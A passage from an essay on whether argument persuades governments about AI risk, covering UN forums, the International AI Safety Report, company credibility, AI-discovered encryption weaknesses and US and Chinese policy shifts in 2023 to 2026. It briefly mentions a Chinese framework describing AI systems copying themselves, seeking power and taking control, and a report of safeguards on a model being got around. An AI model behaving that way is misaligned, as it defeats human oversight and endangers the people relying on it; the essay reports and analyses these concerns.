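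The new name describes the work fairly well. At the network's meeting in San Diego that month, members and company representatives compared ways to automate the testing of models. Professional testers can check each other's methods, so they share more background than most diplomats do. They also have fairly little to lose in a discussion of measurement, which by Naurin's reasoning should make them freer to argue. It is harder to agree on what a government should do when a model fails the test. The network also excludes China, and its members still represent countries. NIST (2026), the American standards agency that houses the US testing centre, said the centre would "continue to advocate for U.S. interests" in the network.

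The UN scientific panel includes Chinese experts. The General Assembly created the panel in August 2025 and appointed its 40 members in February 2026. According to Arab News' *UN chief nominates 40 experts*, more than 2,600 people applied, and members serve in a personal capacity. Minkara explains that they come from universities, companies, campaign groups, governments and international organisations. IISD's *UN Secretary-General Proposes Experts to Serve on Scientific Panel on AI* lists members from Russia, Iran and the United States. *UN Launches Global AI Panel with 40 Experts* reports that the United States asked for a recorded vote on the appointments. It then voted against them, so the panel began work without the support of the country that builds most of the leading models.

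The UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance met for the first time in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026. CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs’ Summary finally published* reports delegations from 163 countries, more than 60 ministers and over 1,000 other organisations. If the delegations had shared two eight-hour days equally, each would have had about six minutes to speak. At the same hours per day, the ten or so members of the Strasbourg working party on nationality, who met for about 34 days, would have had about 27 hours each.

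The table scores the four forums on the features that should help people persuade each other. "Membership" means whether speakers and listeners belong to the same group.

| Forum | Size | Privacy | Politicisation | Membership | Shared background |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| International Dialogues on AI Safety | Good: small meetings | Good: closed talks, published statement | Good: no national delegations | Good: fellow scientists | Good: one field, similar worries |
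| Network of national institutes | Good: ten members | Fairly good: specialist meetings, published advice | Mixed: technical work, national interests | Good among members, but China is absent | Good: methods for testing models |
| UN scientific panel | Mixed: 40 members | Fairly good: experts draft, then publish | Mixed: scientific mandate, American opposition | Mixed: experts from many professions | Mixed: few common methods |
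| UN Global Dialogue | Poor: over 3,000 people | Poor: open by design | Poor: ministers state national positions | Poor: little in common beyond the UN | Poor: different priorities |

Forums that include more governments tend to score lower. The scientists have the best conditions for persuasion but no authority over policy. The Global Dialogue has ministers from across the world, but they could hardly have answered each other's arguments in six minutes.

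Governments also came to Geneva with different concerns from many of the people addressing them. Brookings' *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* reports that in six months of consultations beforehand, which drew over 1,500 written submissions, governments were the only group to rank capacity-building (help with skills, computing power and institutions) first. Most other groups put safety first. If Ulbert and colleagues are right that arguments persuade better when they fit what listeners already accept, a speaker in Geneva would do better to start with how a country without computing power could test the models it imports than to start with loss of control.

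The United States sent a White House adviser, who talked about adoption and economic growth. The co-chairs' summary, which the UN published, described four areas of emerging agreement. Two of these were that AI has great promise if countries weigh its opportunities against its risks, and that gaps in infrastructure and skills affect who benefits. Few governments would have had to change their minds to accept either point.

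Persuasion may be the wrong standard for such a meeting, though. Aneja and Gupta (2026), in *The UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance*, call the Dialogue a rare opportunity at a time when other routes to cooperation are closing. Countries without AI companies have few other chances to question those that have them. Elster would also expect an audience to make self-interested positions harder to defend, although this works only on governments that care what the audience thinks.

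### A climate panel for AI?

The governments that met at Bletchley Park in Britain in 2023 commissioned the International AI Safety Report, a regular review of research on what general-purpose AI can do and how it might cause harm. More than 100 experts, led by Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian pioneer of neural networks, contributed to the second edition, *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and Prunkl, 2026). Twenty-nine countries, the UN, the EU and the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development each nominated one member of an advisory panel, but the experts had full discretion over the content.

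The nominees also "share and promote" the findings in their own countries, according to *International AI Safety Report*, the UK government notice that lists them. Canada nominated its chief science adviser, Mona Nemer. Someone in her position can follow the drafts and then explain them to ministers, which partly solves the problem of delegates who are persuaded abroad but then ignored by their own governments.

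Like the climate panel, the report reviews evidence and does not recommend policies. It can describe what might happen if companies release a model without certain safeguards, but it will not advise a government to require them. The UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI works under a similar rule, which its *Preliminary Report* (2026) calls being "policy-relevant but not policy-prescriptive".

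The main difference from the climate panel is that governments do not approve the Safety Report's summary line by line. Officials therefore cannot weaken the text, and the writers can keep up with the technology. But a minister who dislikes the findings can reject them without contradicting anything his government approved. Time reported that the United States declined to back the 2026 edition. Under the climate panel's rules, the US government would have had to object to particular sentences.

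A climate scientist who doubts a temperature record can usually examine the data, but AI companies hold the most important evidence about their unreleased models and decide which outsiders may test them. Independent writers therefore cannot fully correct for what the companies leave out.

Having two global reports also carries a risk. In the ozone talks, industry used the differences between separate assessments. The UN panel published its preliminary report on 1 July, and its first comprehensive one is due in 2027. Dawn's *UN unveils independent panel on AI* (2026) says the panel aims to do for AI what the climate panel does for global warming. Bengio also belongs to the UN panel, which should make open contradictions less likely, but it gives a government that distrusts him a reason to distrust both reports.

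### Do AI safety researchers form an epistemic community?

In *Field-building and the epistemic culture of AI safety* (2024), Shazeda Ahmed, Klaudia Jaźwińska and colleagues argue that people interested in AI safety have formed an epistemic community, the kind of expert network that Haas described. They trace its ideas to effective altruism, a movement that tries to find out how to do the most good, and to longtermism, the view that the far future matters greatly. They describe how the community sustains itself through web forums, career advice, forecasting, research and prize competitions. Its members have since taken jobs in companies, universities and policy organisations, much as Haas's experts took jobs in ministries.

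Ahmed and colleagues criticize this community, arguing that its ways of recruiting people and producing knowledge reinforce each other, so that moral convictions and factual claims become hard to separate. Their worry about groupthink is reasonable, since newcomers may learn what to believe from the same people who decide whether to fund them. But shared values are part of Haas's definition, so they do not disqualify a group. His test is whether contrary evidence would make its members withdraw from the debate. For AI safety, it is hard to say what that evidence would be, because many of the feared systems do not exist yet.

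Other scholars question how the field defines its subject. *AI safety on whose terms?* (Seth Lazar and Alondra Nelson, 2023) objects to treating safety as mainly a technical problem, because harm also depends on the people and institutions that use AI. *AI Safety for Everyone* (Bálint Gyevnár and Atoosa Kasirzadeh, 2025) reviews the research literature and finds that much of it concerns familiar engineering problems, such as making systems robust, rather than human extinction. If safety research is that broad, many people in the field may not share the worries or policy goals of the community Ahmed and colleagues describe.

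*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) sets out research that scientists from several countries think the field needs, from better tests of models to ways of assessing the risk of losing control of AI. But researchers who agree that loss of control needs study may still disagree about how likely it is and whether to slow development. By contrast, the experts who wanted CFC limits agreed on which gases to cut, and Rowland and Molina's supporters had a mechanism that chemists could test.

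That disagreement makes even distinguished speakers less persuasive. The minister who raised her estimate from 0.2 to 0.69 on the word of an adviser who was right nine times in ten should return to 0.2 if another, equally reliable adviser tells her the chemical is safe. A government that hears Hinton's warnings and then hears an equally eminent scientist dismiss them is in a similar position, and may believe whichever of them gives the more convenient advice.

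Hinton has one advantage as a speaker. He left Google in 2023 so that he could discuss the dangers freely, and in Walsh's theory such a sacrifice is evidence of sincerity. He and Bengio also signed the Center for AI Safety's *Statement on AI Extinction Risk*, which ranks AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Such campaigning may weaken a scientist's reputation for neutrality, as it did Rowland's before the discovery of the ozone hole vindicated him. This would be a bigger problem for Bengio, because he also chairs a report whose authority depends on neutrality.

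### Companies with the evidence and the motive

AI companies know more than anyone else about their newest models, but they also have more to gain from what governments believe. Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (September 2026) described OpenAI and Anthropic trying to convince investors that their businesses were sound while assuring governments that their models were not unacceptably dangerous.

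A company that wants customers has reason to exaggerate what its model can do, and one that fears regulation has reason to play down the harm. A warning about a powerful model can therefore attract customers but also invite regulation. When OpenAI said that its Astra model had reached a "critical" level of cybersecurity capability, some listeners might have taken this as an advertisement. But OpenAI gave up some sales by initially limiting the strongest of those capabilities to trusted testers, which made the warning more believable.

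Employees are in a slightly different position from other speakers. In *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), 1,386 people at frontier AI companies asked the American government to support an international effort to develop tools for deliberately pacing automated AI research. Many of them presumably own shares that would lose value if such tools slowed their employers down, so the request goes against their financial interest. But the request was cautious, since they asked for the means to slow development and not for a slowdown.

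Anthropic has a particular credibility problem because it warns about the dangers of powerful AI while building some of the most capable models. In February 2026 it also dropped its commitments to pause development unilaterally.

Critics can therefore charge, as Habermas would expect, that the speaker's actions contradict its words. Anthropic has answered such criticism fairly consistently since it published *Core Views on AI Safety* in 2023, arguing that powerful AI is probably coming whatever any one company does and that safety researchers need access to the most capable models. It defended the February change on similar grounds, saying that if careful developers paused while others went ahead, the world could end up less safe.

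The argument is coherent because a company that fears an accident, like the governments in the earlier example, may still lose less by racing if its rivals race. Racing therefore does not prove that Anthropic's warnings are insincere. But a company that cared only about money could make the same argument and behave the same way, so a government has good reason to discount the warnings as well as the reassurances.

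A charge of inconsistency also doesn't show whether the warnings are true, since it can be made both by people who think AI is extremely dangerous and by people who think the dangers are exaggerated. An official who concluded that Anthropic was a hypocrite would still not know how dangerous its models were.

### The weaknesses in encryption

A government can get around this problem when it can check the claim itself. *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026) reports that in the summer of 2026 Anthropic, OpenAI and, to a lesser extent, Google began telling American officials that their models were making unexpectedly fast progress on the mathematics behind encryption. The companies spoke to the National Security Agency (NSA), which makes and breaks codes for the government, and to the Commerce Department's testing centre, and the talks stayed secret for months.

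On 2 December the NSA told operators of the most sensitive American networks to "immediately accelerate" their move to post-quantum cryptography, which should also resist quantum computers. *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory* (Tsai, 2026) reproduces the agency's explanation that AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting some current systems. Eight technology companies backed the advice after private briefings, according to Political Wire's *Eight Tech Giants Make Urgent AI Encryption Warning* (2026).

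Three days later Anthropic (2026) published a joint statement with OpenAI. Researchers at the two companies had separately found the weaknesses while testing unreleased models, and had promptly told the American government. The companies said there was no immediate threat to the public and withheld their methods. They also brought forward their own switch to the newer standards by several years, to the first half of 2027, an expensive step they would be unlikely to take for a false alarm.

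Britain's National Cyber Security Centre had confirmed the discovery on 3 December. Its chief technology officer, Ollie Whitehouse, told journalists, "that discovery is new, and that discovery is valid" (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research*). The prime minister's office also agreed with the NSA's assessment (The News International, 2026, *Britain says AI advances pose encryption threat*).

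Some attacks on encryption are very easy to check. In July, Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) described an attack on HAWK, a proposed method for digital signatures, and a faster attack on a simplified version of AES, the most widely used cipher of its type. The cryptographer Matthew Green compared the two in *Some notes about Anthropic's new results* (2026). Anyone could run the HAWK code against a weaker version of the scheme and see within hours whether it recovered the secret keys. The AES result was harder to confirm because, although a computer can check a proof, experts still have to make sure that the theorem means what everyone thinks it does.

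The December findings may be closer to the AES case. VandeHei, who does not name his sources, writes that the companies believed they could plausibly break encryption with enough computing power, but had not done so. If so, the NSA had to follow the mathematics rather than just watch a demonstration, and few other government agencies could have done that. Checkel's condition about novices seems to work in reverse here, since an expert may be easier to persuade of a claim like this because he can verify it himself.

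A forecast offers no such test. Suppose one adviser puts the chance of a major AI disaster at 30% a year and another puts it at 3%, and a minister thinks they are equally likely to be right. If a year passes without a disaster, her confidence in the more worried adviser should fall only to:

0.7 / (0.7 + 0.97) = 0.42

After five years without a disaster, it would still be 0.16. A disaster in the first year would raise it to 0.91, but by then the warning would have failed to prevent the disaster.

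There is a good argument that checkable claims persuade more easily than forecasts, and the encryption episode fits it. But governments accept some forecasts too. In June, intelligence agencies warned that AI-powered attacks on advanced systems were months away (NTD, *AI-Powered Cyberattacks on Advanced Systems May Be Months Away, Intel Agencies Warn*). They already held this view when more than 100 companies made a similar prediction in an open letter in August (Axios, *OpenAI, Anthropic issue dire cyber threat warning*, 2026).

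It is also unclear how much the secrecy helped persuade the NSA. Secrecy gave the agency time to examine the findings before it had to take a public position, but the agency would have wanted secrecy anyway, to keep the methods from other countries. A published proof might have convinced the agency just as well.

More importantly, the companies were asking for something the government already wanted. *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption* (Otto, 2026) reports that the NSA had set a deadline of 1 January for part of the same transition before it issued the advice. The replacement standards were ready, and nobody had to give up a valuable technology to adopt them. Britain kept its timetable, which requires the most important systems to switch by the end of 2030, and Whitehouse used the discovery to insist that existing deadlines were not optional. The new information made both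 governments more certain of a policy they already had.

The administration and the companies apparently agreed less about what to do with the research itself. VandeHei reports that the administration asked the companies to pause this work and that it is unclear whether all of them did. In their joint statement, the companies cited the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser's view that slowing legitimate research would not stop adversaries from making similar discoveries. The NSA then said it was "not slowing down advances in technology, contrary to reports", according to The Straits Times' *US NSA says it is collaborating with AI firms* (2026). If the reports are right, the two sides accepted the same mathematics but disagreed about whether to pause, the question that matters most for frontier AI risk.

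The British confirmation may not be independent evidence either. Whitehouse said his agency had learned of the discovery from its American partner through classified channels. The agency has mathematicians who could have checked the work, but he did not say how it reached its conclusion, and Britain has trusted American intelligence for decades.

Other governments had to take more on trust. Clark and Roussi (2026), in *The US encryption push unnerves Europe’s cybersecurity apparatus*, report that European officials and researchers feared having to rely on American intelligence agencies to judge the security of their own systems. They have reason to be wary, because documents leaked in 2013 led many cryptographers to conclude that the NSA had deliberately weakened an encryption standard. Europeans can examine the post-quantum standards, which are public, but not the evidence for adopting them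 quickly.

A Chinese official would have even less reason to take the NSA's word, and the companies could not show him the mathematics without giving him the means of attack. They could keep the method secret and offer to break a test key he supplied, but only if the attack already worked in practice.

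## Has argument changed any government's position on AI risk?

The encryption findings made two governments move faster on a course they had already chosen. To show that argument can do more than that, we would need a government that changed its position on AI itself, gave new reasons for doing so, and had no election, payment or threat that could explain the change. Several governments have changed their positions since 2023, but there is little evidence of why. Their internal papers are still closed, and no researcher seems to have published interviews with the same officials before and after the change. Most of what outsiders know about private views comes from aides and unnamed people talking to journalists.

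### Britain's turn in 2023

In March 2023 the British government published a white paper on AI that promised a "pro-innovation" approach, with no new law and no new regulator. On 24 May the prime minister, Rishi Sunak, met the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, and the statement issued afterwards listed "existential threats" among the risks they had discussed. In June he announced a summit on AI safety. In an October speech he said that humanity could lose control of AI completely in extreme and unlikely cases, though he added that people need not lose sleep over it.

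The same prime minister was in office throughout, so an election can't explain the change. Nobody is known to have paid or threatened him. His reasons changed along with his position, as Deitelhoff's test requires, and the change followed meetings with people who knew the technology.

Sunak had other reasons to take up the subject. A summit gave Britain a leading role on an international issue after it had left the EU, and it gave an unpopular prime minister something to be remembered for. His new position was also easy to adopt. He said he would not rush to regulate, so the companies that had warned him faced no new legal duties. In October 2025, after leaving office, he became an adviser to Anthropic and Microsoft, which makes his own account less reliable even though he said he would give the pay to charity. He probably did come to believe that the danger was worth studying, but there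 is much less reason to think anyone convinced him that companies should slow down.

Labour won the election of July 2024 after promising binding rules for the developers of the most powerful models. No bill appeared in 2024 or 2025, and the AI Safety Institute's change of name also suggested a retreat from that promise. The change of government doesn't explain the retreat, because the new government dropped its own promise. Press reports said that ministers wanted to align with the Trump administration and attract investment. If so, the government was responding to American power and to Britain's hopes for growth. This is the most likely explanation, but confirming it would require the internal papers.

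The closest thing to a study of British politicians' views comes from ControlAI, a campaign group that had briefed more than 70 parliamentarians on the risk of extinction from AI by May 2025. By December, more than 100 had backed its call for binding rules. The briefings were mostly private meetings with people who knew little about the subject, so Checkel would expect them to be persuasive. But ControlAI did not measure anyone's views beforehand, and politicians who accept such a meeting may already be sympathetic. Few of those who backed the call had any power over government policy.

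### Four summits

Sunak's summit at Bletchley Park began a series. The texts that governments signed changed a good deal from one summit to the next.

| Summit | What governments signed | Who did not sign |
|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Park, November 2023 | A declaration on frontier AI that mentioned "catastrophic" harm; 28 countries and the EU, including the United States and China | No government that attended |
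| Seoul, May 2024 | A leaders' declaration (10 countries and the EU) and a ministers' statement on severe risks (27 countries and the EU) | China, which took part in the ministers' session |
| Paris, February 2025 | A statement on "inclusive and sustainable" AI; about 60 countries, including China and India | The United States and Britain |
| New Delhi, February 2026 | A voluntary declaration largely about access, skills and growth; more than 80 countries, including the United States, China and Britain | No major AI power |

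Governments' response to the Bletchley summit looks more like acculturation than persuasion. Although rivals agreed there on an alarming description of a new technology, signing committed them to almost nothing, and refusing would have left a government conspicuously outside a group that included the United States and China. When the hosts of later summits preferred to talk about investment and access, most governments followed them. Some governments did go further, though, by setting up institutes to test models and keeping those institutes running.

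The refusals are more informative because a government that refuses has to explain itself. Britain said the Paris text lacked practical clarity on global governance and did not deal adequately with national security. At the same summit, the American vice president, JD Vance, said that "hand-wringing about safety" would not win the AI future, according to Platformer's *The Trump administration's AI doomer moment*. Britain was therefore complaining that the text did too little about danger, while the American government thought there was already too much talk of it. Britain's explanation fits what it had said since 2023, but many people suspected it was following the Americans because it refused on the same day.

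Rhetorical coercion can't explain much here, because the United States was willing to refuse in public. Its signature in New Delhi isn't good evidence of a change of mind either. The Americans could sign because the text required nothing they opposed, and Platformer reports that Michael Kratsios, Trump's science adviser, was still complaining that international efforts to govern AI maintain "a general atmosphere of fear".

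### Washington before and after Mythos

The largest change in American policy came from an election. In October 2023 Joe Biden ordered developers of the most powerful models to share their safety test results with the government. Donald Trump revoked the order when he returned to office in January 2025.

Argument may have helped persuade Biden himself, but it wasn't the only influence on him. Bruce Reed, his deputy chief of staff, told the Associated Press in 2023 that the president had been impressed and alarmed by fake images of himself and by voice cloning, and that a *Mission: Impossible* film with a rogue AI as the villain had given him more to worry about.

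The 2026 shift is harder to explain, because the Trump administration changed direction without an election. In April Anthropic let a few companies use Mythos, a model unusually good at finding and exploiting software flaws. Ramkumar, Schwartz and Andrews (2026) report in *How Anthropic’s Mythos threw the White House AI strategy into chaos* that a White House briefing helped alarm Vance. On a call with the heads of the biggest AI companies, he warned that such models could bring cyberattacks on small-town banks, hospitals and water plants. He had mocked this kind of worry in Paris fourteen months earlier.

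Vance said this in private, to people who mostly did not want more regulation, so it is better evidence than a speech. The treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, behaved similarly. *Scott Bessent has been raising the alarm on AI policy* (Cai, Sakellariadis and colleagues, 2026) reports that he was complaining privately about how slowly AI policy was moving. Both accounts depend on people who chose to talk to reporters and may have wanted Vance or Bessent to look serious. Nobody recorded what Bessent thought about AI before April either.

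The responses fit Checkel's condition about novices fairly well. Axios' *Inside the White House's AI power center* (2026) reports that Susie Wiles, the White House chief of staff, had not usually dealt with AI policy and was receptive to Bessent's concerns. David Sacks, who had run AI policy and had long complained of a "doomer industrial complex", knew about the same model and was unmoved. He said on his podcast that "People are treating this like some existential threat" and recommended using AI to strengthen defences. But we would also expect Bessent and Sacks to disagree because of their jobs, since Bessent has to worry about banks and Sacks is a venture capitalist.

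Johnston would have expected the message to be unpersuasive, because the administration disliked Anthropic and was trying to designate it a "supply chain risk" after a dispute over military use of its models. Officials took the danger seriously anyway, and the NSA began using Mythos to look for flaws in Microsoft's products. As with the encryption findings, the government could check the claim for itself, and this seems to have mattered more than its opinion of the company.

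### The order that Trump nearly signed

Persuading some officials did not settle the policy. Trump was due to sign an order on 21 May setting up a voluntary review of powerful models before release, but he cancelled the ceremony with about three hours' notice. According to *AI Governance by Phone Call* (Frazier and Rozenshtein, 2026), Sacks had telephoned him that morning without other officials knowing. Sacks reportedly passed on concerns that voluntary review could turn into licensing, slow American companies and give China the lead. Trump then told reporters that he didn't want to "get in the way of that lead".

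This is one of the clearest recorded cases of a conversation changing a government's decision on AI, and the change was away from oversight. The call was private, and Sacks was a trusted member of the president's circle. Another source said that Trump "just hates regulation", so Sacks may only have reminded him of what he already thought, which would not be persuasion in the strict sense. But Hanrieder complained that scholars look for persuasion only where they like the result, and anyone who counts Vance's alarm as persuasion because it followed a briefing should also count this call.

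Trump signed a revised order on 2 June that gave the government up to 30 days with a new model before release, down from up to 90 in the cancelled draft. Axios' *Trump dodges AI rules for now with latest executive order* (2026) credits Sacks with the shorter period and with keeping the scheme voluntary when others wanted it mandatory. Changes like these usually come from bargaining.

The White House order *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* keeps the old justification and adds a new one. It still opens with a refusal to stifle innovation through "overly burdensome regulation", then adds that advanced AI introduces "new national security considerations".

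Commentators disagreed about how much had changed. *Trump's new AI executive order drastically shifts the administration's stance* (Cameron, 2026) called the order a fundamental shift from a hands-off approach. CSIS's *New Light-Touch Trump AI Cyber Executive Order* read the postponement and the softer wording as evidence that technology executives could delay White House policy. Both can be right if several officials had changed their minds about the danger and then had to bargain with others who hadn't.

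Events later that month make the government's motives even less clear. On 11 June Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, told Bessent that his staff had found a way around the safeguards on Fable, another Anthropic model. Fortune (2026) reports that he stressed his concern about every company's frontier models. Amazon was a large investor in Anthropic, so the warning went against one of its interests, which should have made it more believable. Yet the government acted only against Anthropic, imposing export controls that led the company to withdraw both models. Adam Thierer, quoted in R Street Institute's *Trump promised to bring order to AI oversight. That lasted 2 weeks* (2026), thought the administration's priority had become "taking down Anthropic". If he is right, officials used the evidence of danger in an existing quarrel with the company.

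Voters are another possible cause. GZERO Media pointed out that only a minority viewed AI positively and that many feared for their jobs. Shortly before the cancelled ceremony, Steve Bannon and more than 60 other Trump supporters had asked the president for mandatory testing. Staff changes mattered as well. Sacks had stepped back from daily work and his colleague Sriram Krishnan was about to leave, so part of the shift came from replacing some of the people who had dismissed the risk with people who had not.

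*Inside Trump's new AI playbook* (Curi, 2026) reports that part of the White House AI task force's job in October was to reconcile "fiercely divided" factions in the Cabinet. Vance and Bessent were both members of the task force, according to *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton* (Carter, 2026). Argument and demonstration together probably convinced both men that AI had become dangerous to computer systems Americans depend on. This is the best-supported case of persuasion in the record on AI, but it concerns a single fact about what models can do. The persuasion doesn't extend to loss of control, and there is little sign that Trump was persuaded.

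### What China has said about losing control

At the White House in September 2026, Xi Jinping said that the development of AI should always be "under human control". Roytburg notes that speakers including Yoshua Bengio had told the UN Security Council nearly the same thing a day earlier. But Chinese officials had already used almost the same phrase in ethical guidelines for AI in 2021, before ChatGPT existed. They used it again in the Global AI Governance Initiative, which Xi announced in October 2023, two weeks before the Bletchley summit. If there was any borrowing, the speakers are as likely to have borrowed from China as Xi is to have borrowed from them.

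The Chinese government's account of the danger has become more specific, however. In September 2024 a national standards committee published a safety framework that described AI systems acquiring resources, copying themselves, seeking power and trying to take control from humans. The red lines that scientists had proposed at the IDAIS meeting in Beijing six months earlier covered some of the same behaviour. The scientists may have influenced the committee, as Soviet physicists may have influenced their government on missile defence. Alternatively, the committee's experts could have read the same research papers as the scientists. Nobody has published an interview that would show whether the scientists influenced the committee.

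Public statements are weak evidence here because Beijing has reasons to make them whatever it believes. Suppose a Chinese government that truly feared losing control of AI would call for human control 90% of the time, and one that only wanted to restrain the leader in the race would do so 80% of the time. An observer who thought the two equally likely should, after hearing the call, put the chance of real fear at:

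0.5 × 0.9 / (0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.8) = 0.53

An act that required a sacrifice would be much stronger evidence. If a government that fears AI would restrict the release of its own best open models 30% of the time, and one that doesn't would do so only 5% of the time, seeing the restriction would raise the probability that the fear is real from 0.5 to 0.86. China has instead encouraged companies to give their models away, and nobody can recall a model once people have downloaded it. This is some evidence against real fear, although Chinese officials may believe that only future systems will be dangerous.

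China's proposals for governing AI have also served its other interests. In July 2026 it launched the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization with 29 countries, none of them a major Western democracy, and offered it to poorer countries as a way to share the technology. Pakistan, a founding member of the organization, warned at the Security Council against using safety to deny technology to others, which Roytburg reads as a criticism of American chip controls. Loosening those controls was one of Xi's main requests in Washington that week. China's stated position has been steady since before 2023, but one can say little more with much confidence. Whether its leaders have privately grown more worried is unknown.

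### Human control of nuclear weapons

China's public position on military AI shifted within a few months in 2024. The United States, Britain and France had said in 2022 that humans should keep control over the decision to use their own nuclear weapons, and in May 2024 an American official publicly urged China and Russia to do the same. In September, China declined to endorse a broader, non-binding text on military AI that about 60 countries supported. But when Biden and Xi met in Lima in November, they affirmed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons.

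China's belief probably did not change. There is no good evidence that China ever meant to let a computer decide on a nuclear launch, and the statement did not require it to change anything. The Americans may have convinced Chinese officials that it was harmless to say humans should make that decision. Rhetorical coercion could also explain the statement, since no government could easily defend the opposite view in public. So could a small courtesy to a president with two months left in office. Brookings describes the statement as a mutual declaration that fell short of a formal agreement. That made it easy to give, so it reveals little about why China gave it.

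Trump's government took up a similar idea two years later. After Trump met Xi in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026, Bessent said on television that the leaders had agreed that "humans should always be involved in any military decisions" made by AI. In the same interview he said that no "major military operation" should begin without a human, which is a much narrower rule. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) also reports his view that American companies must keep their lead because it is the best defence against dangerous Chinese models. Persuasion isn't needed to explain the agreement, since both armed forces already said they kept humans responsible for the use of force, and both countries kept racing.

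### Talks between Washington and Beijing

American and Chinese officials first met to discuss AI risk in Geneva in May 2024. The Americans raised Chinese misuse of AI, the Chinese objected to American restrictions, and no second round followed while Biden was president. In September 2026 the two countries held what officials called their "first" AI dialogue, which was the first within their trade negotiations. Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI, to maintain close communication* (2026) reports that the Chinese commerce ministry described the talks alongside tariff cuts and an investment council.

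Trump had reopened the subject in Beijing that May. MLex's *US, China agree on AI safeguards for advanced models* (2026) reported an agreement to establish shared guardrails, but The Next Web interpreted Trump's remarks about guardrails and Nvidia's chips as little more than a procedural signal. In *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* (Chow, 2026), former American officials said talks would help Washington learn about China's advances and vulnerabilities, so some of the interest in talking had nothing to do with agreement.

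At the September summit the two governments agreed to hold further talks on the risks and benefits of AI and to set up a channel for reporting incidents. Berkowitz (2026) points out in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that they left unclear which incidents would count and what each side would have to tell the other. The White House said both sides had agreed to call the technology "super intelligence", but Xinhua still called it artificial intelligence in *Urgent* (2026).

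Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, had asked the Security Council for a similar channel on 23 September, but his speech can't have prompted the proposal because Bessent had been pressing it on Chinese officials since the previous weekend. Bessent may have got the idea from the companies earlier, in private. He had become the administration's main contact on Mythos in the spring and was proposing an international warning system by the autumn, as one would expect of an official who had been convinced that such incidents could spread. The channel is therefore the most likely example of persuasion inside one government leading to an agreement with another.

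It is harder to find anyone who was persuaded by the other side. That same week Trump told the UN that the United States rejected any "globalist scheme" to control AI, and he posted that he wanted to leave the technology "exactly where it is". China agreed to the channel within days, which suggests that it had few objections. A simple trade of safety for chips doesn't explain the agreement either. The Commerce Department tightened China's access to advanced chips three days before the Shenzhen meeting. BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) reports that the leaders still agreed on "minimum guardrails" there. A warning channel requires little of either country and is useful to both, even if each thinks the other is wrong about everything else.

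Trump and Xi are due to meet again in Miami in mid-December. How their governments use the channel will be better evidence than what the two leaders say in Miami, especially if one government uses it to report an embarrassing failure by one of its own models that the other could not have discovered.
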